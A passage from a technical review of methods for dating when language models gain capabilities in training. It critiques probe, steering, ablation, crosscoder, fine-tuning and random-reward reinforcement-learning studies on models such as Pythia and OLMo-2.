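Reblitz-Richardson bases his claim that the model encodes moral meaning from context on a different test. The 200 context-dependent pairs are divided into four groups of 50, according to whether the moral difference lies in the motive, the target of the action, its consequence, or the roles of the people involved. He trained a probe on three groups and tested it on the fourth, whose contrasting words barely overlap with those of the other three. On the finished model, the probe averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for a bag-of-words classifier on the same test.

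A probe's success on a new group is more informative than agreement between probes that share their training data, because memorised words don't help on a group that doesn't contain them. However, all four groups may still share a cue. The moral sentences contain words such as "protect", "safe", "welcome" and "innocent", and the immoral ones contain "humiliate", "hurt", "unwelcome" and "guilty". A bag-of-words classifier treats these words as unrelated, so what it learns about "protect" doesn't help it with "safe". But language models tend to give words with similar connotations similar activations, so a probe that had only learned to separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones could do well on a new group without using any moral meaning from context.

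Some pairs don't fit this explanation. In one, giving bread to a "hungry" stranger is the moral version and giving it to a "wealthy" stranger is the immoral version. A fairer baseline would be a classifier on fixed word vectors, like the one that Pimentel and colleagues compared with BERT, because such vectors capture connotations and a bag of words doesn't. Without that comparison, the 25-point advantage over the bag of words shows that the probe generalises beyond particular words, but not that the model combines them.

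Accuracy on the transfer test passed 70% by step 3,000, while the ordinary probe took until step 5,000 on the same pairs. This is surprising because the transfer test is harder. The likely reason is that the ordinary onset averages all 16 layers, including those where the probe works poorly, while the transfer scores seem to come from the layers where it works best.

### A replicated change that was mostly scale

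Accuracy on the moral words levelled off at around 95% from step 4,000, so Reblitz-Richardson looked for a measure that would keep moving. He added random noise to the activations and recorded how much the trained probe could tolerate:

σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6

where h is the activation and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000 the average σ* fell from 18.3 to 4.7, as though the model's encoding of moral words had become more fragile while accuracy stayed the same.

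The context-dependent pairs showed a similar decline, which appeared again in a replication with four seeds. Reblitz-Richardson had required in advance that σ* drop by at least 1.0 between steps 7,000 and 30,000, and by more than the variation between seeds. It dropped by 2.19, and the largest standard deviation between seeds was 0.84. By the usual standards for probes, this was a robust pattern.

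Rescaling every layer's activations to the same typical size at every checkpoint mostly removed the fall in σ*. For the moral words, the rescaled σ* rose from 13.8 to 15.0 over the period in which the raw figure fell by three quarters. For the context-dependent pairs, it rose from 4.1 to 5.9. A fixed amount of noise disrupts small activations more than large ones, so the raw measure had largely tracked the size of the activations. All four seeds reproduced the same artefact because they used activations from the same checkpoints.

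Reblitz-Richardson says the problem affects only comparisons between layers, where activations grow about eightfold from early to late. His results suggest that it also affects comparisons between checkpoints. The raw σ* fell in the early, middle and late layers, but the average stayed level after rescaling. That would be unlikely unless the activations had also changed size during training.

### Flat probes during a rise in accuracy

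A probe pattern can be robust and free of any obvious artefact without tracking the capability of interest. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied a late stage of training that rewarded OLMo-2-1B-Instruct for correct final answers. They tested 13 checkpoints, from step 200 to step 2,600 of that stage, on 1,319 grade-school maths problems. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

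To test whether the model's internal representation of mistakes had also changed, the researchers took solutions the model had got right and planted an error in an early step. They added 3 to a number, swapped an operator such as plus for minus, or changed the scale of a result. The model then continued from the altered step, and a linear probe had to detect the error from the activations at a later number that depended on that step. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked examples with an error above those without, where 0.5 is chance level.

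The score for the added 3 stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no upward trend. Scores for the other two errors stayed within similarly narrow ranges. Bangera and Gupta then repeated the measurement at five checkpoints for all 17 layers (counting the input embeddings) and at six token positions. The layer profile had almost the same shape every time, rising steeply from chance, peaking around layer 6 and declining towards the output.

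They slightly understate the noise by writing that the variation between checkpoints was within the half-width of the confidence interval at every token position. Their table shows larger variation at three of the six, for example 0.034 against a half-width of 0.020. This doesn't overturn the result, because five independent noisy measurements of an unchanging quantity would typically span about 1.2 half-widths, and only layer 13 varied by more than two.

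A flat curve might just mean that the probe was insensitive, so the study also checked that its method could detect a change. The same kind of probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer token and close to chance at the intermediate reasoning steps.

The curve's level was much less robust than its flatness. At layer 11, on the same token, scores were around 0.8 in the main analysis and averaged 0.933 in the repeat. The authors attribute the higher scores to a larger set of training examples for the probe. With a threshold of 0.9, the error would have counted as never readable in the main analysis and as readable throughout in the repeat.

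Anyone who used these probes to find out when the model got better at maths would have seen no improvement. The probes measure how readable a planted error is, and the model evidently got more problems right without that changing. The title's conclusion, that this training doesn't alter the "mind", goes much further than the evidence, which covers one kind of arithmetic mistake in one small model whose accuracy rose by 3.3 points. The series also begins at step 200, so it can't show whether the representation changed before then.

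## Information that can be read and information the model uses

In Bangera and Gupta's study, probe scores stayed flat while the model's answers improved. In other studies, probe scores were close to their maximum long before the model answered correctly. To interpret either result, a researcher has to separate three properties that can appear at different points in training.

In the earlier example of true and false sums, information about whether a sum is correct is readable at layer 8 if a probe there can tell "17 + 5 = 22" from "17 + 5 = 24". The model uses that information if changing it inside layer 8 changes the model's verdict in the expected way. The information shows in the output if the model's answers to the two sums differ. The probe might first succeed at step 1,000 and the intervention at step 20,000, while the answers might first differ at step 30,000. A report that the model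 "learned to check sums at step 1,000" would then be wrong for anyone who defines the capability by the model's answers.

A probe can read information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. *When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (2026) describes linear probes on a transformer for linked data tables. The probes tested for properties such as which table a cell belongs to, and they scored at or near their maximum even when the model had random weights. Training raised the scores by less than 0.014, and at two trained checkpoints they were lower than before training. Each layer of this transformer, like each layer of a language model, adds its result to the activations it receives, so information from the input can stay readable in later layers even if the network does nothing with it.

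A model can also use information that a probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, changing the activations for an object changed the predicted count, although a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, a probe read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing the activations there no longer affected the prediction, probably because the model had already moved the count to the position it predicts from.

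### Answers a probe finds before the model gives them

Billa's small transformers are the most detailed example of a gap between the information a probe can read from a model and what the model outputs. The gap described earlier for copying in the smallest model also appeared on the other seven tasks, which include addition and parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones), and all eight tasks showed it at every size Billa probed. Each model was trained on all the tasks at once, but each task had its own linear probe, which predicted the next character of the correct answer from the final layer.

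A trained probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Comparing two numbers is easy for a probe, because a weighted sum can count the tens digit ten times as heavily as the units digit and subtract one number from the other. Billa warns that on some tasks, including this one, a probe can score well before the model has had any training. Parity looks like better evidence, because flipping any one bit changes the answer and no weighted sum of separate bits behaves like that. A linear probe could therefore succeed only if the model had already done most of the computation.

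However, the scoring weakens the parity result. The model writes "ODD" or "EVEN" one letter at a time, and the probe is scored on each letter. If the probe's activations come from text that already contains the earlier letters of the correct answer, as Billa's description suggests, only the first letter requires any knowledge of parity. A probe that guessed the first letter and got the rest right would average six correct letters in seven, or 86%, and Billa's parity probes scored between 87% and 94%. The same strategy would average 91% on "LESS" and "GREATER", and the comparison probes scored between 94% and 97%.

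Another problem with parity is that some of its acquisition dates may reflect lucky guessing. The pass mark is 50%, which a model would reach by always answering "ODD". Billa requires three passing checkpoints in a row, but early checkpoints are only 100 steps apart, so a model guessing at random would meet this requirement after 14 checkpoints on average, or 1,400 steps. The parity dates range from step 300 to step 3,700 across all models and difficulty levels.

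The copying task provides more convincing evidence. Its digits are random, so later digits can't be predicted from earlier ones, and a digit can reach the answer position only through attention. Just before acquisition, probes identified 76% to 96% of the digits correctly, depending on the model, compared with 10% by chance, so the information had clearly reached that position.

After the final layer, only a normalisation step and the readout remain, and the readout is itself a linear classifier. Billa's probe therefore shows that a classifier trained for one task can beat the one the model uses for all of them. He and colleagues similarly concluded from the readout's early reorganisation in Pythia that a date based on answers may only show when the readout improved. That is a good reason to report both dates. But the readout is part of the model, and a user gets only what it produces, so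 the later date is the right one for a capability defined by answers.

Billa's main result is that a different internal change, a fall and recovery in the effective number of dimensions that the activations occupy, came before acquisition for every hard task. This ordering is weak evidence, because the fall happens within roughly the first 1,000 steps and the "hard" tasks are the ones that typically take thousands of steps to learn, so any change that early would precede them.

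### Removing information to see whether it matters

To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher can take it out. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed this as a way to get from probe results to claims about behaviour. In the simplest version, the researcher trains a linear probe and then deletes the direction it relies on:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Here h is an activation and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Every altered activation is zero along w, so this probe can no longer separate the examples. A probe with a different direction might still work, so the researcher repeats the procedure until no linear probe does better than chance. The model then finishes its computation from the altered activations.

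Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT's representations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured the effect on the predictions. They found that high probe accuracy for a property doesn't mean the model uses that property to predict words.

The method assumes that a model will perform worse without information it uses, but the results can mislead in two ways. Deleting many directions also destroys any other information they carried, so performance may drop for unrelated reasons. To check for this, the researcher deletes the same number of random directions and compares the drops. The model may also have a second copy of the information, at another token or in a form that linear probes can't detect, and perform as well as before. A drop much larger than the one from random deletion is therefore good evidence that the model uses the information,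 but the absence of a drop is weak evidence that it doesn't.

A removal test can also show whether the information helps or hurts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a point in training when a 160-million-parameter model scores below chance on a forced choice involving repeated names. A linear direction in the model's activations encoded whether a name had appeared before. If this direction caused the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%, and to 23.0% when the researchers subtracted four times as much. Removing control directions did not have the same effect, although the difference was much narrower in a retrained copy of the model. The direction was apparently helping, and the errors came from somewhere else.

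### Three measures in the same models

In "Lagged Coupling", Xun measured readability, output and the effect of steering side by side in six sizes of Pythia model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The measurements used four families of template tasks. One tests a plain contrast between answers, one adds misleading surface cues, one has a correct answer that goes against the model's default prediction, and one adds related but wrong material.

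Two of the measures are AUROC scores. AUROC is the name for the ranking score that Bangera and Gupta also used, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For readability, Xun applied it to a linear probe, and for the output, to the model's own answer score:

s(x) = (score of the designated answer) − (highest score of any other token)

An AUROC based on the readout's raw scores, before softmax, measures whether the output separates the two kinds of example, which is a weaker requirement than answering correctly. A model could answer "true" to every sum, but with a larger margin when the sum is true, and still get a perfect AUROC of 1.

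For steering, Xun added the probe's direction ŵ, with length 1 and strength λ, to the activations at the probed layer, and measured the average change in the answer score:

e(λ) = average of [s(x) with λŵ added − s(x) without it]

Xun compares the probe direction with random directions of the same size. The reported figure, z, is the number of standard deviations between the probe direction's effect and the average effect of the random directions. Xun treats values between −2 and 2 as indistinguishable from random.

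The probes scored at least 0.990 throughout, but the output improved slowly, and 43 of the 48 steering results fell within the random range. Xun gives the full series for four sizes, and most of it appears here.

| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.665 | 0.711 |
| 2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.857 | 0.968 |
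| 6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.896 |
| 12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.662 | 0.752 | 0.815 | 0.909 |

The gap between probe and output is large at all four model sizes. Xun also says that the output develops later in larger models, but the table doesn't support this. With a threshold of 0.7, the 6.9B model passes first, at step 16,000. The 2.8B and 12B models pass at step 32,000, and the 1B model passes last.

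### What the probe scores and steering failures show

Xun describes readability as present "ab initio" (from the beginning). But the study has no checkpoint before step 1,000, and Xun reports neither an untrained baseline nor a control task. The scores show that the information was readable by step 1,000, but not whether training made it readable. In template tasks, positive and negative examples may differ in a few fixed words, and a probe might detect those words even in a network with random weights.

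*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) illustrates what the missing baseline, a randomly initialised model, could reveal. It probed eight pretrained language models for two kinds of geometric information. Scores were roughly 0.7 for both kinds, but the pretrained models outscored randomly initialised ones by 0.174 to 0.220 on the first and by only 0.041 to 0.051 on the second.

The steering result is also less uniform than "43 of 48" suggests. Of the five combinations outside the random range, one was an isolated positive and four were negative, meaning that a push towards the answer made it less likely. Those four came at steps 1,000 and 2,000, where all 12 results were negative, including the eight that Xun counts as indistinguishable from random. If steering had no effect and each sign were an independent coin flip, the chance of 12 negatives would be 1 in 4,096. The results aren't fully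 independent, since the models share their training data and the tests share their templates. Still, "inert" seems the wrong word for this period, because steering along the probe's direction probably did make the answer less likely.

The size of the push is a further difficulty. Xun measures "headroom", the typical size of the activations' component along the probe's direction. In the 12B model, it grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training, so a push of length 1 went from 26 times the typical component to less than half of it. Xun reports that the response stayed flat at other strengths but doesn't list them, so readers can't tell how large the strongest push was. At strength 1, no effect exceeded 0.016 in the answer score, which would move one of two equally likely answers from 50% to 50.4%.

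Xun also claims that the model increasingly ignores this component, because the effect of a unit push, divided by the headroom, is tiny at the end of training. That ratio can't support the claim. Suppose a unit push always changes the answer score by 0.002. When the headroom grows 57-fold, as it did in the 12B model, the ratio shrinks 57-fold, but the component's normal contribution to the answer (its size times the model's sensitivity to it) grows 57-fold.

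Even a perfectly executed steering test could miss information that the model uses along another direction. A layer might hold two copies of the true-or-false signal, one clean and one noisy, with later layers reading only the noisy one. A probe would put most of its weight on the clean copy because it predicts the labels better. Steering along the probe's direction would then do almost nothing, even though the model uses the information. Xun recognises part of this problem and presents the test as a check on the assumption that a good direction for reading is also good for steering. The study is fairly strong evidence against that assumption in Pythia. It doesn't show when in training the model began to use the information, and its preregistered tests for an onset of steerability were indeterminate.

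### Larger pushes and smaller parts

A more forceful intervention can produce a clear onset. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, Jianshu She, Li and colleagues (2025) steered the top ten layers of CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, instead of a single layer. To find a direction for anger, they paired scenarios that would provoke anger with scenarios for other emotions, took the difference in activations for each pair, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most. They did this at checkpoints 15,000 steps apart and had ChatGPT rate the anger in the steered text.

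Steering had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while the results for sadness, surprise and disgust were still inconclusive at the end. The model could write angry text on request before steering could produce it. On multiple-choice questions, steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones, which resembles the early negative effects in Xun's results.

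The 68% figure depends on how the researchers found and applied the direction. PCA picks the direction of greatest variation, which may have nothing to do with anger, and before 48% of training the anger directions looked like noise. Early failures may mean only that the researchers had no usable direction to add, and a trained probe might have found one. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint on a little dialogue first, so the 68% figure applies to the fine-tuned models. It is also unclear how strongly they applied the direction, because the methods section gives a multiplier of 40 for all experiments, but according to the limitations section about 10 worked best for the Crystal models.

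In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an activation a model needs. They split the activations into components, gave each component a weight between 0 and 1, and penalised the total weight so that most components would shrink towards zero. They rebuilt the activations from the weighted components and put them back into the model. They tested seven models, with eight checkpoints and six layers each, and chose the weights with different goals.

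| What the kept components had to preserve | Share kept | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Error in rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 73.0% | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| What a trained linear map could pass to the model's output stage | 83.4% | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 | 0.959 |

An error of 1 means the rebuilt activations are no closer to the originals than the average activation is. With 6.6% of the total possible weight, the rebuilt activations had an error of almost 1, yet the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The quantity in the second row is closest to what a probe measures, and preserving it took more than twelve times as much weight. Most of the variation that a probe could use seems to make little difference to the model's predictions.

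The exact ratio shouldn't be taken too seriously, because Bernas and colleagues used one penalty strength for goals measured on different scales. The kept components are also sufficient rather than necessary, and a different small set might work equally well. Although the paper's title includes the word "when", the researchers say their results don't provide onset times. The trend over training also differed between models, with the substitutions disturbing predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models and less in EuroBERT-210M.

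Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed individual features through training. They used a crosscoder, a network that learns a single dictionary of features for two or three checkpoints at once, so that a researcher can compare the same feature at each of them. Their tests used sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. For each feature, they estimated what would happen if they set it to zero:

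m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

IE = m with the feature at zero − m with the feature intact

A positive indirect effect (IE) means that the feature helped the model choose the correct verb. The relative indirect effect is the size of the IE at one checkpoint divided by the total size across all the checkpoints compared.

In Pythia-1B, accuracy on these sentences rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then levelled off. The features behind this accuracy kept changing, as the relative effects of three of them show.

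| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Someone who tested only the answers would have concluded that nothing happened after 4 billion tokens. A model can therefore acquire an ability and start using a particular feature for it at very different points in training, even when both measurements are sound.

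The relative effect discards the sign and overall size of a feature's effect, both of which matter for a claim about use. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets 0.5 for each. Bayazit and colleagues partly deal with the loss of size by looking only at the features with the largest effects. They estimated the effects from gradients instead of switching off every feature in turn, and they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a causal relationship. The dates are also coarse. The preposition feature became important at some point between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which is nearly the whole of training.

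## Showing that the capability was absent before

To claim that a model gained a capability at a particular point in training is also to claim that it lacked the capability before. If a researcher says that a model learned to check sums at step 20,000, she has to show that it could not check them at, say, step 19,000. But she can observe only that the earlier checkpoint failed her test, and it could have failed for several reasons.

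| State of the earlier checkpoint | How it might look with sums | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is absent | It guesses, whatever she tries | Failure under many prompts and after a stated amount of extra training |
| Present but not elicited | It can check sums, but answers "yes" where her scorer expects "true" | A better prompt or scorer |
| Partly formed | It judges sums without a carry correctly and guesses the rest | Separate scores for easy and hard sums, or a measure of the internal mechanism |
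| Quickly learnable | It fails under every prompt, but a few hundred examples are enough | Brief fine-tuning, compared with the same fine-tuning on a much earlier checkpoint |

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model can score the same before fine-tuning whether an ability is latent or absent. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one takes more.

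### What zero successes rule out

Suppose the researcher asks a checkpoint to work out 100 sums and it gets none right. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A model that fails all 100 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of about 3%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 straight failures, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

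Asking a model 100 different sums once each doesn't show whether it always solves the same 3% of sums or has a 3% chance of solving any sum. In the second case, a user who can recognise a right answer has about a 95% chance of getting one in 100 tries at the same sum. The trials also have to be independent. If the model always outputs its most likely token, it will give the same answer every time it is asked the same sum, so 100 attempts count as one trial.

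The 3/n rule only suits tasks where guessing almost never works. On true-or-false questions, a checkpoint with no ability gets about half right. If a checkpoint gets 50 out of 100, the upper bound on its accuracy is about 59%, so it might know the answer to 17% of the questions and guess the rest. Open-ended questions are better for showing that a capability is absent, because their answers are harder to guess.

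### When the test is at fault

More trials don't help if the test hides the ability. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the last checkpoint from OLMo-2 7B's main pre-training stage scored 2.5% on arithmetic word problems. It could answer a question and then invent another one, and the scoring program sometimes graded a number from the invented part. When the researchers scored only the text before the invented question, the same checkpoint got 41.5%.

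The new rule also reversed the order of two checkpoints. The next checkpoint the researchers tested, from the start of the following training stage, scored 13.5% under the original rule and 14.5% under the new one. Anyone who used the original scores to date an improvement in arithmetic would have placed it between these two checkpoints, where scores under the new rule drop sharply. The researchers haven't validated the new rule either, so neither pair of scores is a reliable measure of arithmetic.

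Prompt format can have a similar effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that two Qwen base models did much worse when the questions came in the official chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply.

Even a perfect test can understate what a model can learn from a given amount of data if the checkpoint tested comes from the middle of a longer run. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, towards the end of a run, so a mid-run checkpoint hasn't had the full reduction. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models whose entire training lasted 20 or 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints consistently did worse on general tasks and mathematical reasoning. A failure at the 20-billion-token checkpoint therefore doesn't show that 20 billion tokens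 are too few to learn the task.

### Prompts and fine-tuning

Prompting does not change the weights, so it is the method least likely to teach the model anything. But a prompt with eight worked examples may teach the model the task's rule as well as the layout. To check, the researcher can use examples from a different task with the same layout. If the checkpoint improves just as much, the layout alone explains the improvement.

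A model's failure when prompted is weak evidence that it lacks a capability. *Amuro and Char* (2024) tested pre-training checkpoints with varying numbers of examples in the prompt and found a group of tasks on which performance never changed. The paper describes these tasks as "never learned during pre-training", but the results show only that these prompts didn't elicit an improvement.

Fine-tuning on correct answers can bring out more, and it can also teach the task from scratch. Donoway and colleagues propose telling these apart by how much the model has to take from the data. They use the same coding idea as Voita and Titov, but update the model itself instead of a probe. The excess description length is

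EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the cost of label i in bits (−log₂ p, as before) when the model first meets it, n is the number of labels, and L is the fine-tuned model's average cost per label on new data.

Two hypothetical checkpoints both guess at first, at 1 bit per label, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples brings both to 0.15 bits. The first reaches 0.15 bits after 10 examples and the second after 600, so their EDLs are 8.5 and 510 bits. The first checkpoint probably already had most of the ability. However, EDL has no cut-off between eliciting an ability and teaching it, and its value depends on the training algorithm.

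Some of those bits may also reflect learning the format, such as answering with only "true" or "false". Donoway and colleagues treat this as an early transient, separate from acquiring the capability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* used a control that suits this problem, fine-tuning on worked solutions with every number masked. These show the model how a solution is laid out but none of the arithmetic. Full solutions started to help at earlier checkpoints than masked ones. The evidence is thin, because the researchers had to recover the scores from an old figure and have no results for individual seeds.

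The researcher should also give a much earlier checkpoint the same fine-tuning. If that checkpoint performs as well after equally few examples, the model probably learned the task from the examples, and the pre-training between the two checkpoints made little difference.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, but it can only reward answers that the model itself produces. A large gain therefore suggests that the checkpoint already had something to build on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found the largest gains where earlier training had included some difficult problems but not many, which fits the "partly formed" state in the table.

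Researchers can check whether reinforcement learning added a capability by giving the original checkpoint many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@32, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to its checkpoints, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school maths problems. They found sharpening only when they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, and conclude that reinforcement learning on its own expands what a model can do.

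A rise in pass@32 does not by itself show that a model has gained a new ability. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@32 of 28%. If training raises that rate to 10%, pass@32 rises to 97%, even though the model could already solve the problem. Even after 32 straight failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is nearly 9%.

Their study is still an important warning against early claims that a capability is absent. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. The 18% comes from runs that improved, and on some seeds between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning didn't help. A researcher who had tried only one seed might have reported that the checkpoint couldn't learn the task.

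### Random rewards as a control

Training with correct rewards gives a model information about which answers are right, so it may teach the model the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a 2026 study of OLMo-2 7B, removed that information by assigning each reward by coin toss. The study builds on an earlier result, described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

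One explanation is that the model had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination on the grounds that its datasets aren't among the model's listed training sources, but this seems weaker evidence than the reconstruction test. The OLMo study mostly avoids contamination by generating new word problems from templates.

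At each of 500 training steps, the model wrote four answers to one problem. With correct rewards, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. With random rewards, each answer was equally likely to earn 1 or 0. The algorithm compared the four rewards with their average, so rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 would make the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely. The researchers ran four seeds with correct rewards and eight with random ones at each checkpoint. The gains below are averages in percentage points.

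| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards | Name of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 | Dormant |
| 3,896 billion tokens (end of main pre-training) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 | Receptive |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 | Autodidactic |

Mid-training is a later stage of training on a smaller, curated set of texts. The researchers interpret dormant checkpoints as lacking the basic knowledge that training could build on, and receptive ones as having that knowledge but needing feedback on which answers are right. Autodidactic, or self-taught, checkpoints can improve without that feedback.

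The random reward works as a control because it carries no information about correctness, so it can't have taught the model any answers. Any gain must therefore come from the checkpoint, the prompts and luck. Hewitt and Liang used random tags for a similar purpose with probes.

The control is much more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. Random rewards push the model in no consistent direction, so a run improves only if chance favours useful behaviour. Even at the autodidactic checkpoint, only four of the eight runs improved by more than ten points.

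Accuracy before training did not predict how a checkpoint responded to it. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5%, so by an ordinary test they were equally incapable. After training with correct rewards, the four runs from the earlier checkpoint scored between 3.5% and 8.5%, and the four from the later checkpoint scored between 16.5% and 55%. But with four seeds per checkpoint, even a difference in the same direction on every seed can't reach conventional statistical significance.

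### What the random-reward study leaves open

An ability described as "dormant" could still have been present. If the checkpoint at 34 billion tokens got about 0.5% of its sampled answers right, only about 2% of its groups of four would have contained a right answer. In the other groups, all four answers would have earned 0, and a model learns nothing from equal rewards. Only about 10 of the 500 steps could have taught it anything, so the failure may be due as much to the method as to the model.

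The number of runs matters too. Treating each training run as a trial, zero large gains in four runs leaves an upper bound of 53% on the chance that the next run succeeds. (The exact formula is needed here, because 3/n is only a good approximation for larger n.)

The result also seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' success at 4 billion tokens. They trained their smaller model on text that was about 20% mathematics, whereas OLMo-2's main pre-training used mostly web text, and they continued reinforcement learning until it converged instead of stopping at 500 steps. We therefore can't tell from a token count alone when a model becomes able to learn arithmetic. *Probe with Participation Trophies* allows for this kind of dependence by defining reachability as the best average score that a stated set of training procedures can achieve within a stated budget. The timing also varied by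 task within OLMo-2. At 462 billion tokens, correct rewards brought it to 97.5% on questions about invented people and cities, but to no more than 8.5% on arithmetic.

The scoring problem also affects the main result. If the checkpoint at the end of main pre-training could already solve around 40% of the problems, part of the 79.5-point gain came from learning to stop after the answer. The researchers no longer had the full outputs needed to rescore those runs.

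The boundary between the receptive and autodidactic stages is the least secure part of the study. The researchers chose the learning rate for their random-reward runs after an exploratory search on mid-training checkpoints only, which may have favoured those checkpoints. Mid-training also added material similar to the test problems and changed the learning-rate schedule. The average effect of random rewards also varied widely across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points at only three of them.

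### Hidden progress before visible success

The clearest evidence that a model can change internally while its scores stay flat comes from small networks trained on a single task. Barak and colleagues (2022) studied one such task, sparse parity, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The network sees a string of n bits and must predict whether the number of ones in k secret positions is odd or even. If there are three secret positions and the network has found two, it still does no better than guessing, because the third bit can flip the answer. Accuracy therefore stays at chance until the network has almost the whole solution, and then rises abruptly.

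The number of steps before the rise grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of k. A blind search for the right positions would take about as long, so the timing alone can't show whether the network had been making progress. The mathematical analysis by Barak and colleagues indicates that it had, because training slightly favoured the secret positions from the start and gradually amplified them without visibly affecting the error rate or the loss (the quantity that training minimises).

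Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found something similar in small transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. These networks show grokking: they soon fit their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then start getting them right. The researchers worked out the algorithm in the finished network, which treats addition as rotation around a circle. It relies on identities such as

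cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

where a and b are the numbers to add and w sets the speed of rotation. Knowing the algorithm, they could measure how much of it earlier checkpoints contained. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the rotation mechanism during the plateau, and finally removed the memorised solution.

In both cases, the network could not do the task on new inputs during the plateau, but it had learned something towards it. A checkpoint late in the plateau is closer to success than an early one, even if the two have the same score, much like the OLMo-2 checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens. Probes that recover answers early suggest that language models can also have partly formed abilities, as does the success of Baherwani and colleagues in patching later attention patterns into a failing checkpoint.

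Later research has mostly extended these findings. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that some researchers suspected grokking was peculiar to transformers until others observed it in simpler networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2023 explanation in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient generalising one. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised stops doing so after further training on too little data. The survey also reports that researchers can induce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights, so the length of the plateau depends on the training setup as well as the task.

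The survey also notes that progress measures are limited in practice because researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could do this because they had worked out the whole algorithm for modular addition. Without a comparable account of how a large model solves word problems, a researcher wouldn't know which internal changes to look for while the scores were still flat.

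## Sudden change, gradual change and the choice of metric

Reports often call a steep rise, such as the one that ends a grokking plateau, "sudden emergence", a phrase that mixes three assertions.

| Assertion | What it means for the sums | What it takes to show it |
|---|---|---|
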